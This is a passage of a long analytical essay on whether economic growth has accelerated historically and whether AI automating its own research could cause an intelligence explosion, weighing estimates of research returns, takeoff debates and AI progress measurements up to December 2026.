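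Christiano thinks China would probably have industrialised within a few more centuries. Chinese population more than doubled in the 18th century, and a delay of 500 years is normal in a model like Roodman's. Garfinkel replies that the population grew largely because potatoes and maize from the Americas could grow on poor land. He cites estimates that between 1600 and 1840 China's industrial sector shrank by half and income per person fell by about a quarter. If those estimates are right, Chinese population growth is poor evidence of an approaching industrial revolution.

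The two also disagree about whether having many causes makes growth smooth. Garfinkel lists seven ways in which farming societies differed from industrial ones, including their energy sources, education, financial institutions and use of science. Christiano answers that seven causes would normally change at different times and produce a smooth curve. An abrupt change requires them to change together. Garfinkel thinks they did, within a few centuries, because some of them helped cause others. That is plausible, but he admits that historians' accounts of these links are never fully satisfying.

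Economic historian Anton Howes, who joined the discussion, points out that innovation can be hard to see in output figures. Even a brilliant improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would barely have changed total output, because most of the economy was farming. The growth rate could therefore jump when an already inventive sector became a large part of the economy, even if invention had been speeding up gradually.

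### Would separate modes make an explosion less likely?

Roodman accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and thinks they may all be in the past. But he disagrees that a history of episodes rules out a singularity. If a new mode doubled output every few days, and another mode followed after a similar number of doublings, that next mode could arrive within weeks and double output in minutes or seconds. The series of modes would then form a hyperbola in steps.

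Roodman's main complaint is that growth modes lack a theory. He notes that, taken literally, Hanson's model implies that the growth behind every later revolution was already under way among our ape-like ancestors. The model gives odd results even for recent history. In the version that simply adds the modes together, the industrial mode made up about half of world output in 1903. If it had doubled every 15 years until then, it would have been smaller than one person's subsistence income in the early 15th century.

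Hanson answers that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. This would explain why industry didn't start among foragers, but it requires a rule for when each mode becomes possible. In *Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*, Day and Walter had already built a formal model in which societies switch between phases of growth or collapse. So a theory of separate growth modes is possible, though it needs more assumptions than one based on feedback between people and ideas.

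Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, thinks the choice between the models matters less than it seems. In *A note on historical economic growth*, he calls accelerating growth a reasonable but ambiguous fit to the past. If better data showed separate modes, he would still expect a good chance of explosive growth this century, because Hanson's extrapolation also points to it. His case that AI could cause such growth rests mainly on economic theory, so ancient data showing separate modes would weaken it only somewhat.

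Christiano argues for acceleration by measuring history in doublings of world output instead of years. *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling has taken since the year 0: 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The next two were slower, taking 20 years and more than 20. He thought the "smart money" was on acceleration eventually resuming, but had little idea whether it would start in 2025, 2045 or 2075.

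A reader of that post replied that counting in doublings makes the recent slowdown look worse. World output had doubled three times since 1965, while annual growth had fallen from about 6% to 3.5%. Before then, growth had nearly always sped up over three doublings. Christiano answered that his data series left out the benefits of new kinds of goods. That explains why their numbers differ but doesn't remove the slowdown. In the later debate with Garfinkel, he accepted that decades of slower growth make stagnation more likely.

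### What would separate the models

Better population figures for the farming era would be the most useful evidence. Output grew about 190-fold during Hanson's farming mode. A hyperbola with b = 0.55 implies that the growth rate rose about 18-fold over that period, while a single exponential mode implies a constant rate. Fairly rough data would be enough to distinguish the two, provided the errors at several widely spaced dates were well below a factor of two.

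Growth within a mode may not be exponential either. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find that productivity rises by roughly the same amount each year, not the same percentage. If it starts at 100 and rises by 2 points a year, growth is 2% at first but only 1% once productivity reaches 200. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, had suggested that the yearly amount changed at a few points in the distant past. History would then still have separate modes, but percentage growth within each would gradually slow instead of staying constant.

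We can't tell from past data whether there will be another step. Hanson suggests looking for a small part of the economy that already grows at the new rate. Suppose such a sector makes up 0.1% of output and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 3% a year. It adds only about a tenth of a percentage point to total growth in the first year, but after ten years it makes up more than 40% of the economy. But fast-growing sectors nearly always slow down as they get larger. When Hanson wrote, computer hardware had doubled every year or two for decades, and growth in the whole economy had not sped up to match.

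If growth has followed a hyperbola, acceleration is normal and the slowdown since the 1960s needs explaining. On Hanson's view, a slow decade is not evidence against a new growth mode, because a new mode can stay invisible until shortly before it takes over. The earlier modes don't determine when the next would arrive. If the Industrial Revolution was a one-off, the historical record does not imply either further acceleration or a new mode. Garfinkel nevertheless thinks that someone who knew only that growth had jumped twice should put the chance of another jump above 50%.

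## How an intelligence explosion would work

Curves fitted to the past can't show how fast progress would be if machines did the research that improves machines. Economists have turned I. J. Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion into an equation whose constants researchers can try to measure.

### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concludes that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

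It follows from the definition that the first machine could design a better one, but not that an explosion would result. For that, each new machine must also design a better one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) notes that Good leaves this step implicit. The improvements also must not shrink too fast. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, the successor designs one that is 5% better, the next improvement is 2.5%, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good expects, yet none is ever more than about 21% better than the first.

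A machine could also be far better than any single researcher without being better than thousands of them working together. Running many copies of the machine would probably close this gap. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. In one set of tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on tasks that would take a researcher up to a day. At that rate, OpenAI's computing power could do the work of about 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way.

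That estimate assumes that a system as good as an expert would need no more computation to run than today's systems, but such a system might need far more at first. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, considers a system that needs thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people.

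### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), so that critics could see which step they were rejecting. He calls a machine of at least human level AI, one more intelligent than any human AI+, and one as far beyond the cleverest human as that person is beyond a mouse AI++. His premises are:

- There will be AI before long.
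- If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
- If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++. But "before long" could mean centuries and "soon after" could mean decades, so his conclusion allows for a much slower process than "explosion" suggests.

Chalmers has two reasons to expect AI. The brain is a physical system that a computer could in principle imitate, and evolution produced intelligence without any understanding of it, so engineers should be able to produce it too. He expects AI+ to follow because people will probably build AI by a method that they can keep improving, such as writing better programs or using faster computers. (Having children is a way of producing human-level intelligence that doesn't improve in this way.)

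The step to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis fails for the machines whose improvements shrank from 10% to 5% to 2.5%. Chalmers considered the thesis the most promising target for critics, and in *The Singularity: A Reply* he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators on his paper had concentrated on it.

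Each premise also carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create better ones. A war or other disaster could stop them, governments could forbid the work, or the machines might lack the motivation to build successors. The condition makes the argument easier to defend but less useful as a forecast, since a law against self-improving AI would prevent the explosion without making any premise false.

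In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) argues that the hypothesis relies on implausible assumptions about growth and that Chalmers's defence doesn't make them plausible. The proportionality thesis is hard to test without a unit of intelligence, and it doesn't account for how long each generation takes to design. If every generation were 10% better than the last but took twice as long to design, the thesis would hold but progress would slow down.

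### When each doubling comes faster

Forethought gives a simple example of the role of time. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same computers can run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If they take three papers and then four and a half, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and the formula gives infinite efficiency after eight months. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before, and slows down if it takes more.

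Economists write the same idea as

(dA/dt)/A = c·R^λ·A^(−β)

where A is the quality of AI software, R is research effort, and c, λ and β are constants. The left side is the growth rate of A. If λ is below 1, twice as many researchers make less than twice as much progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work. A positive β means that improvements get harder to find as the software gets better.

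Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers, so R is proportional to A, and the equation becomes

(dA/dt)/A = k·A^(λ−β)

where k is another constant. This is the hyperbolic growth law with b = λ − β. Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β, or in other words if r = λ/β is greater than 1. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the previous one.

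The table shows three cases in which the first doubling takes six months and λ is 1.

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 135% | 100% | 85% |
| 2nd doubling (months) | 8.1 | 6 | 5.1 |
| 3rd doubling (months) | 10.9 | 6 | 4.4 |
| 5th doubling (months) | 19.7 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 10th doubling (months) | 87 | 6 | 1.4 |
| Time for all ten, about a 1,000-fold gain | 26.7 years | 5 years | 2.7 years |
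| Formula reaches infinity | never | never | after 3.4 years |

Whether growth accelerates depends only on r, but how quickly it accelerates also depends on λ. If r is 1.3, each doubling takes 85% as long as the last when λ is 1, and 92% as long when λ is 0.5.

Progress can be fast at first even when r is below 1. If r is 0.7 and millions of automated researchers cut the time for the first doubling to a month, the software would become about 30 times better in ten months.

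### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research, because in steady growth r equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. For instance, the typical computer algorithm for large problems has become about 28% more efficient each year, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees have grown by about 7% a year. These rates give an r of 4, although Forethought warns that job and degree numbers are a poor measure of research on algorithms.

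Better data exist for particular kinds of AI. Forethought cites an estimate for r of 1.4 for image-recognition programs, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Other central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 1.6 for the amount of training data that game-playing systems need. Allowing for improvements that these figures leave out, such as better use of tools after training, Forethought puts r at about 1 to 4. It lowers this range to 0.5 to 2 for a future in which the stock of chips stops growing.

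In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill (2025) used published papers to measure research effort. Their central estimates for image recognition, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% range lies entirely above 1 only for language models, where it runs from 1.07 to 3.2. They think the method is weak because it leaves out ideas from other fields, such as a technique from image recognition that language models now rely on.

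Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method using OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025. Its computing budget grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language-model training roughly tripled each year. If computing power gets two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, total research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, and r is about 0.96. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) set the growth of both research effort and efficiency at threefold a year and got an r of exactly 1.

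| Estimate | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought, chips still increasing | – | 1–4 |
| Forethought, fixed stock of chips | – | 0.5–2 |
| Ho and Whitfill, papers in three fields | 1.2–1.9 | 0.4–3.2 |
| Ho and Whitfill, OpenAI's staff and computing | 0.96 | – |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 1 | – |

The estimates fall on both sides of the critical value, and their errors are much larger than their distance from it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly calls the evidence inconclusive, but treats accelerating growth as plausible enough to prepare for. It cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of machines reaching human level.

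### What the estimates imply

Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results for the three fields to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half.

A λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high, because it means that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress, even though Chan and colleagues themselves list duplicated work among the things that slow research down. With the same r but a λ of 1, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17, so the doubt about λ affects the timing more than the conclusion. An r below 1 would remove the acceleration.

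In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) present a more cautious model. They assume that automating AI research initially makes software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. They put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, after adjusting for limited computing power and for AI becoming smarter as well as more numerous. They also let r fall as software approaches a ceiling, which they place between a million and 10^16 times the efficiency of the first fully automated researchers.

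Davidson and Houlden's simulations give about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years. For comparison, ChatGPT came three years after GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic. They don't expect 30 years of progress in one year without a fundamentally new kind of AI. They describe these estimates as a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the upper limit on progress in particular is largely a guess.

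These models start once AI does all the research. Until then, better software adds less to research effort, because people still do part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close the current loop is to sustaining itself, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. Doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points to the index. With r at 1, growth accelerates only if those 4.5 points more than double research effort, so each point must raise research effort by roughly 15%.

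Cunningham and colleagues' best evidence was a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said AI made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, so this works out to a compound productivity gain of about 9% per point. The researchers think the engineers probably overestimated the benefit, but also that the gain per point is rising, so the recent figure could be closer to the threshold than the average for the whole period.

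### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing for experiments and only 10% for the final training of models it released. Automated researchers might therefore spend most of their time waiting for results.

Ho and Whitfill show how much limited computing power could hold back research. Suppose research effort equals L^(1/3)·K^(2/3), where L is the number of researchers and K is computing power. If K stays fixed, a thousand times as many researchers produce only ten times as much research. The value of r that determines whether an explosion occurs is then a third of the estimate, which puts all their central values between 0.3 and 0.6. If every researcher needed a fixed amount of computing power, extra researchers would add nothing unless computing power also grew.

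Forethought replies that better software also reduces the computation each experiment needs. If a new method trains the same model with half the computation, a laboratory can run twice as many tests on the same chips. But this helps only if tests of the old size remain useful. If the best models have also doubled in effective size, and only tests on a matching scale show what works, the laboratory can run no more useful tests than before.

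The dispute is largely about how well small experiments predict large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. But the transformer, the design behind modern language models, improves large models much more than small ones, so a laboratory that tested it only on a small scale might have underrated it.

Past data can't settle this, because research staff and computing power grew together. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from new chips. If so, the estimates of r are too high for a world with a fixed supply of chips. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover. The experiment would be expensive, but it would address the point on which the estimates differ most.

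### Tasks that resist automation

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can do 90 days' worth of the work. If AI does its part ten times faster, the project takes 9 + 10 = 19 days, a little over five times faster than before. If AI does its part a thousand times faster, the project still takes just over ten days. However fast the AI becomes, the ten days of human work limit the gain to a factor of ten.

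The limit rises as AI learns to do more of the remaining work. If only one day of work is left for people, the maximum speed-up rises from 10 to 100. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which automation can still produce an explosion if it spreads quickly enough through both software and chip research. They add that nobody has good data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much those tasks will slow the rest.

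Progress might instead come in spurts. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that depends on two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses half the computing power, eliminating one's share only halves the total. Some improvements also have a clear limit. A program that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as fast. Laboratories could therefore see several months of rapid acceleration that then stops, and the early figures would look much like the start of an explosion.

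### Ideas that get harder to find

The equation already accounts, through β, for ideas getting harder to find, which critics often raise as an objection. This difficulty need not stop acceleration, as chips show. Each further improvement has taken much more research than the last, yet according to Forethought, the cost of computing has halved about five to seven times for every doubling of total research spending. That corresponds to an r of 5 to 7, although the spending includes equipment as well as researchers.

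The objection is stronger if β rises, as it might with a fixed stock of chips. Researchers have had larger computers every few years, and each new scale may have brought new easy discoveries. Without more chips, they would have to keep searching at the same scale. Eventually r must fall to zero, because there is a limit to how good a program can be on a given computer.

Forethought argues that this limit is unlikely to lie just above human ability, since people are probably only the first animals clever enough to do science, not the cleverest possible. This is a good reason to doubt that machines would stop at our level, but it doesn't show that r would stay above 1 until they reached the limit.

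### The time each cycle takes

The equation assumes that every improvement feeds back into research immediately. In practice, someone has to find the improvement, build it into a model and put the model to work, and training a leading model can take three months or more. Ord calls the time each loop takes the generation time. He proves that, however much each generation improves, ability can't reach infinity in finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough.

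He takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. If AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, they can then think twice as fast and make the next doubling in one year, the next in six months, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If no doubling can take less than a month, growth becomes exponential from the sixth doubling onwards and there is no singularity, though speed still increases 4,096-fold every year.

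Ord thinks a sequence like this is quite plausible: growth starts at the pace of human research, accelerates as machines shorten the research cycle, continues at a steady but very high rate once the cycle can get no shorter, and levels off near some ceiling.

Laboratories could shorten the cycle by making training more efficient. In Forethought's example, a 30-fold gain in efficiency could let a laboratory train a model in a third of the time with ten times as much effective computation. Laboratories could also improve existing models without retraining them from scratch. Nobody knows how much either method could shorten the cycle.

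### Yudkowsky and Christiano on sudden change

People also disagree about how much warning there would be if the loop were strong enough to cause an explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects little. Davidson and Houlden quote his 2013 forecast of an explosion lasting "months or years, or days or seconds".

Much of Yudkowsky's case comes from human evolution. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about six or seven million years ago. Human brains are three or four times as large as chimpanzees' and have broadly the same parts, yet humans have built cities and spacecraft while chimpanzees still use sticks and stones. Evolution made these changes by the same slow process of selection as before, and he sees no sign that each gain in intelligence took more effort than the last. In the equation, he is arguing that β was small.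 If AI is similar, a modest improvement in design could take a system from limited usefulness to abilities far beyond ours.

Paul Christiano replied in his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for producing technology, so an ability to accumulate knowledge could remain undeveloped until it happened to help them survive or reproduce. AI companies, by contrast, constantly look for useful abilities. Before anyone builds an extremely powerful system, someone will probably have built a slightly worse one and put it to work. These earlier systems will already have sped up research and the economy, so the most powerful ones will arrive in a world that is changing quickly.

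Culture also weakens the comparison with chimpanzees. A person who grew up alone could not build a spacecraft, and much of the difference between the species comes from knowledge people gathered over thousands of generations. Changes in the brain may have let people accumulate this knowledge without making each individual vastly more capable. But AI systems start with much of what humanity has written down, so they might gain from a similar change much faster than our ancestors did.

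Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now. He called this a "slow" takeoff, although the world economy has never grown that fast. Yudkowsky expects no such period. He thinks regulation and slow adoption could keep AI's effect on output small until systems become powerful enough to act without much human cooperation. People would see impressive demonstrations before then, but the economy would not yet be transformed.

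Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find shorter-term predictions on which they disagreed. Christiano gave an 8% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky, but only by a factor of about two, and both had thought it unlikely.

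An intelligence explosion may also begin without showing up in economic output. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI could become much better at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the results quickly, without improving as fast at most other work. Research inside AI companies could then accelerate smoothly for months while the economy grew at its usual rate. The build-up would be gradual, as Christiano expects, but it would appear in AI research instead of in output, where he expects it. The change would therefore look as sudden to everyone outside the companies as Yudkowsky expects. For this reason, Chan and colleagues want companies to report how much of their research AI does, and Ord wants them to report their generation times.

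## What AI measurements show up to December 2026

If AI had begun to speed up its own development, test scores and research results would probably change before the wider economy did. Several data series now run to November 2026. The clearest break is in mathematics, and there is none in world economic output.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index already has one trend break, in 2024. In September of that year OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The best models of the older type gained about 6 points a year. Epoch AI finds that the best score overall has risen by about 14 points a year since the release. The new trend also started nearly 5 points above the old one, equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. If the old trend had continued, the best score would now be about 147.

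Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the actual record, 174, in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*. The previous high was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch's trend line, fitted to models released up to June, had projected 168 for that week, with a 90% range of 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 was at the top of that range and about five months ahead of the trend. A week later, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched it, so the score is unlikely to be a fluke.

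It is too early to call this a second break. In mid-August the record was still 2 points below the line, so part of the jump made up for a slow summer. The index rose by 27 points a year measured from the June record, but by 21 from December 2025. Epoch also re-estimates the scale as it adds results, so a November score isn't strictly comparable with a line drawn from September's data.

A straight line on this index can still mean exponential growth in software efficiency. At Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 4.5 points per doubling, 14 points a year corresponds to about three doublings, or an eight- to ninefold annual gain.

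### The length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. It times human experts on each task, then finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that the original tasks ranged from programming steps of a few seconds to research problems designed to take eight hours. This range let METR put models from six years on one graph, which no single older test could do because none was both easy enough for the earliest models and hard enough for the latest.

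METR originally found that this length, the "time horizon", doubled every seven months. It revised the test in 2026, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons* puts growth under the new version at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses doubling times of 4 and 4.5 months. METR had already noticed a possible speed-up in 2024, though from only six data points, and growth in the Epoch index also sped up that year. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both series measure largely the same models.

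*METR Time Horizons* predicted that the faster pace would end in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been rapidly increasing the share of their computing power used for reinforcement learning. A rise in that share from 2% to 50% multiplies the computing power used for reinforcement learning by 25, on top of any growth in the total, and can happen only once. The Epoch index shows no such slowdown so far.

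The time horizon is becoming harder to measure. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for the November 2025 model, with an upper limit of more than 20 hours because METR had so few long tasks. At an 80% success rate, the horizon was only 27 minutes. By November 2026, the longer figure would have risen to about 39 hours if it doubled every four months, or about 16 hours if it doubled every seven. The starting estimate is so uncertain that it would be hard to tell from a single new score which rate was correct.

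Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up programming.

### Open problems in mathematics

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. No earlier year had more than four. The best-known result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, which he had found with Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the proof runs to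 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs.

The jump is large compared with the older record. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* finds that notable conjectures have had a half-life of about 100 years. At that rate, mathematicians would settle about two out of 100 open conjectures in three years and need more than 50 years to settle 32.

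A jump like this doesn't require a jump in ability. Suppose a model's chance of solving a problem is

chance = 1/(1 + e^(−(a − d)/s))

where a is the model's score on the Epoch index, d is the score at which the chance is 50%, and s sets how gradually the chance rises. When a is far below d, extra ability achieves almost nothing. Near d, a small gain makes a large difference.

Results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, follow this pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved under 10% of the hardest group and Claude Fable 5 solved 88%. Their index scores were 150 and 162.5, a difference of less than a year's progress at the usual rate. Fitting the formula to these two models gives d = 156.5 and s = 3. It then predicts 67% for GPT-5.5, which scored about 75%. (Epoch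 assumes a curve of this kind for every test when it calculates the index, so a reasonable fit is unsurprising.)

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving each of 100 equally hard open problems. If it gains 7 points every six months and s is 3, that chance rises to 17% after six months and 68% after a year. The expected number solved rises from 2 to 68 in a year, while ability rises at a constant speed. Real open problems vary much more in difficulty, which would spread the solutions over a longer time, but the count could still rise far faster than the index.

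The amount of effort also changed. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems after trying about 4,000. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the problems took about three hours of computing on average, at a very rough cost of $100 to $1,000 each. No group of mathematicians has ever worked through 4,000 open problems in this way. More attention to open problems can raise such counts even if AI doesn't improve. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed from "open" to "solved" on one website between January 2024 and August 2025, partly because people found that some had been solved years earlier.

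Counterexamples make up 21% of OpenAI's 372 results. djbinder similarly finds that they account for a fifth of AI results on the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. These data don't support the explanation that machines are simply good at searching for counterexamples.

The number of solved problems has therefore clearly broken from its trend, while the ability behind it may have grown smoothly. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which introduces a set of unsolved problems, school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024, but by the end of 2025 models were solving problems meant for top experts. Open problems were the next level of difficulty. If ability keeps rising steadily, results on the 100 most-discussed problems should become less frequent once only much harder ones remain.

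### How much AI speeds up AI research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence on whether the feedback loop has started. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff from mid-August to late October 2026. The study's main weakness is that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, and attributes most of it to AI. Human researchers still direct the work and use the models mainly as assistants.

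This finding depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi says that the public models alone could be read as a single step up, with no faster trend before or after it. The unreleased models rule out that reading. Some of the acceleration could still be Anthropic catching up with OpenAI. In September 2025 Anthropic's best model was 3 points behind OpenAI's on Epoch's index, and by June 2026 Anthropic held the record.

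Anthropic staff who used the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, a much larger effect than METR reported. METR (2026) had warned in May that an earlier staff survey was weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. A 12-fold gain in productivity can be consistent with a twofold gain in progress, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour has a weight of one-third and computing power two-thirds, as in Ho and Whitfill's example, 12 times as much labour on the same chips produces only 2.3 times as much research, and six times as much labour produces 1.8 times as much.

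Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but finds it hard to say by how much. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes him as saying that a full account of the causes would be commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That is a plausible reason for Anthropic's redactions, but they prevent outsiders from checking METR's most important judgements. For example, METR reports no sign of major bottlenecks, but thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of them.

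In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario in which AI takes over its own development in that year, used METR's findings to revise its forecasts (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). METR judged that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, since 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8,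 or 1.74. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup this large by November.

They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean a system that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

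| Method | Date of superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, restricted to runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-up gained per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

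The dates agree fairly well, but the methods share much of their evidence. Nearly all extrapolate a trend from about a year of data at one company. If METR has overestimated the speed-up, or Anthropic's staff have overestimated their productivity, several of the dates are too early. Even if the figure of 1.7 is accurate, it doesn't show that the speed-up will keep growing. That depends on whether the number of automated researchers grows faster than research gets harder.

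The group's forecasts have also moved a long way in both directions. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reports that at the end of 2025 the group postponed its date for superintelligence to 2034. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had dismissed the original scenario as science fiction, and the AI safety researcher Fazl Barez disagreed with its timeline. Both spoke before METR's study, so neither was responding to the new evidence. thezvi, by contrast, argues that people surprised by the study should have seen the acceleration earlier.

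### Output, adoption and profits

The world economy is still growing by roughly 3% a year, as it did before ChatGPT. US output per hour grew by 2% to 3% in 2024, which is not unusual given the post-war average of about 2%.

Businesses are adopting AI gradually. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI, rising to more than 60% in computing and publishing. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that the share of companies reporting any effect from AI on operating profit was flat at 37%.

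The revenue of AI companies has grown much faster. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in 2026. Todd points out that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total, growth in the total speeds up and looks faster than exponential, even if each company keeps growing at the same rate, as in the example of the two bank accounts.

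Revenue is still the series to watch for anyone who accepts Hanson's advice to look for a small sector that already grows at the new rate. Suppose AI companies' revenue equals 0.1% of world output and rises eightfold each year. If all of it were extra output, it would add 0.7 percentage points to world growth in the first year and 5.6 in the second. Much of it replaces other spending, but at that pace, either revenue growth slows within about three years or world economic growth changes visibly.

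### How large these jumps are by historical standards

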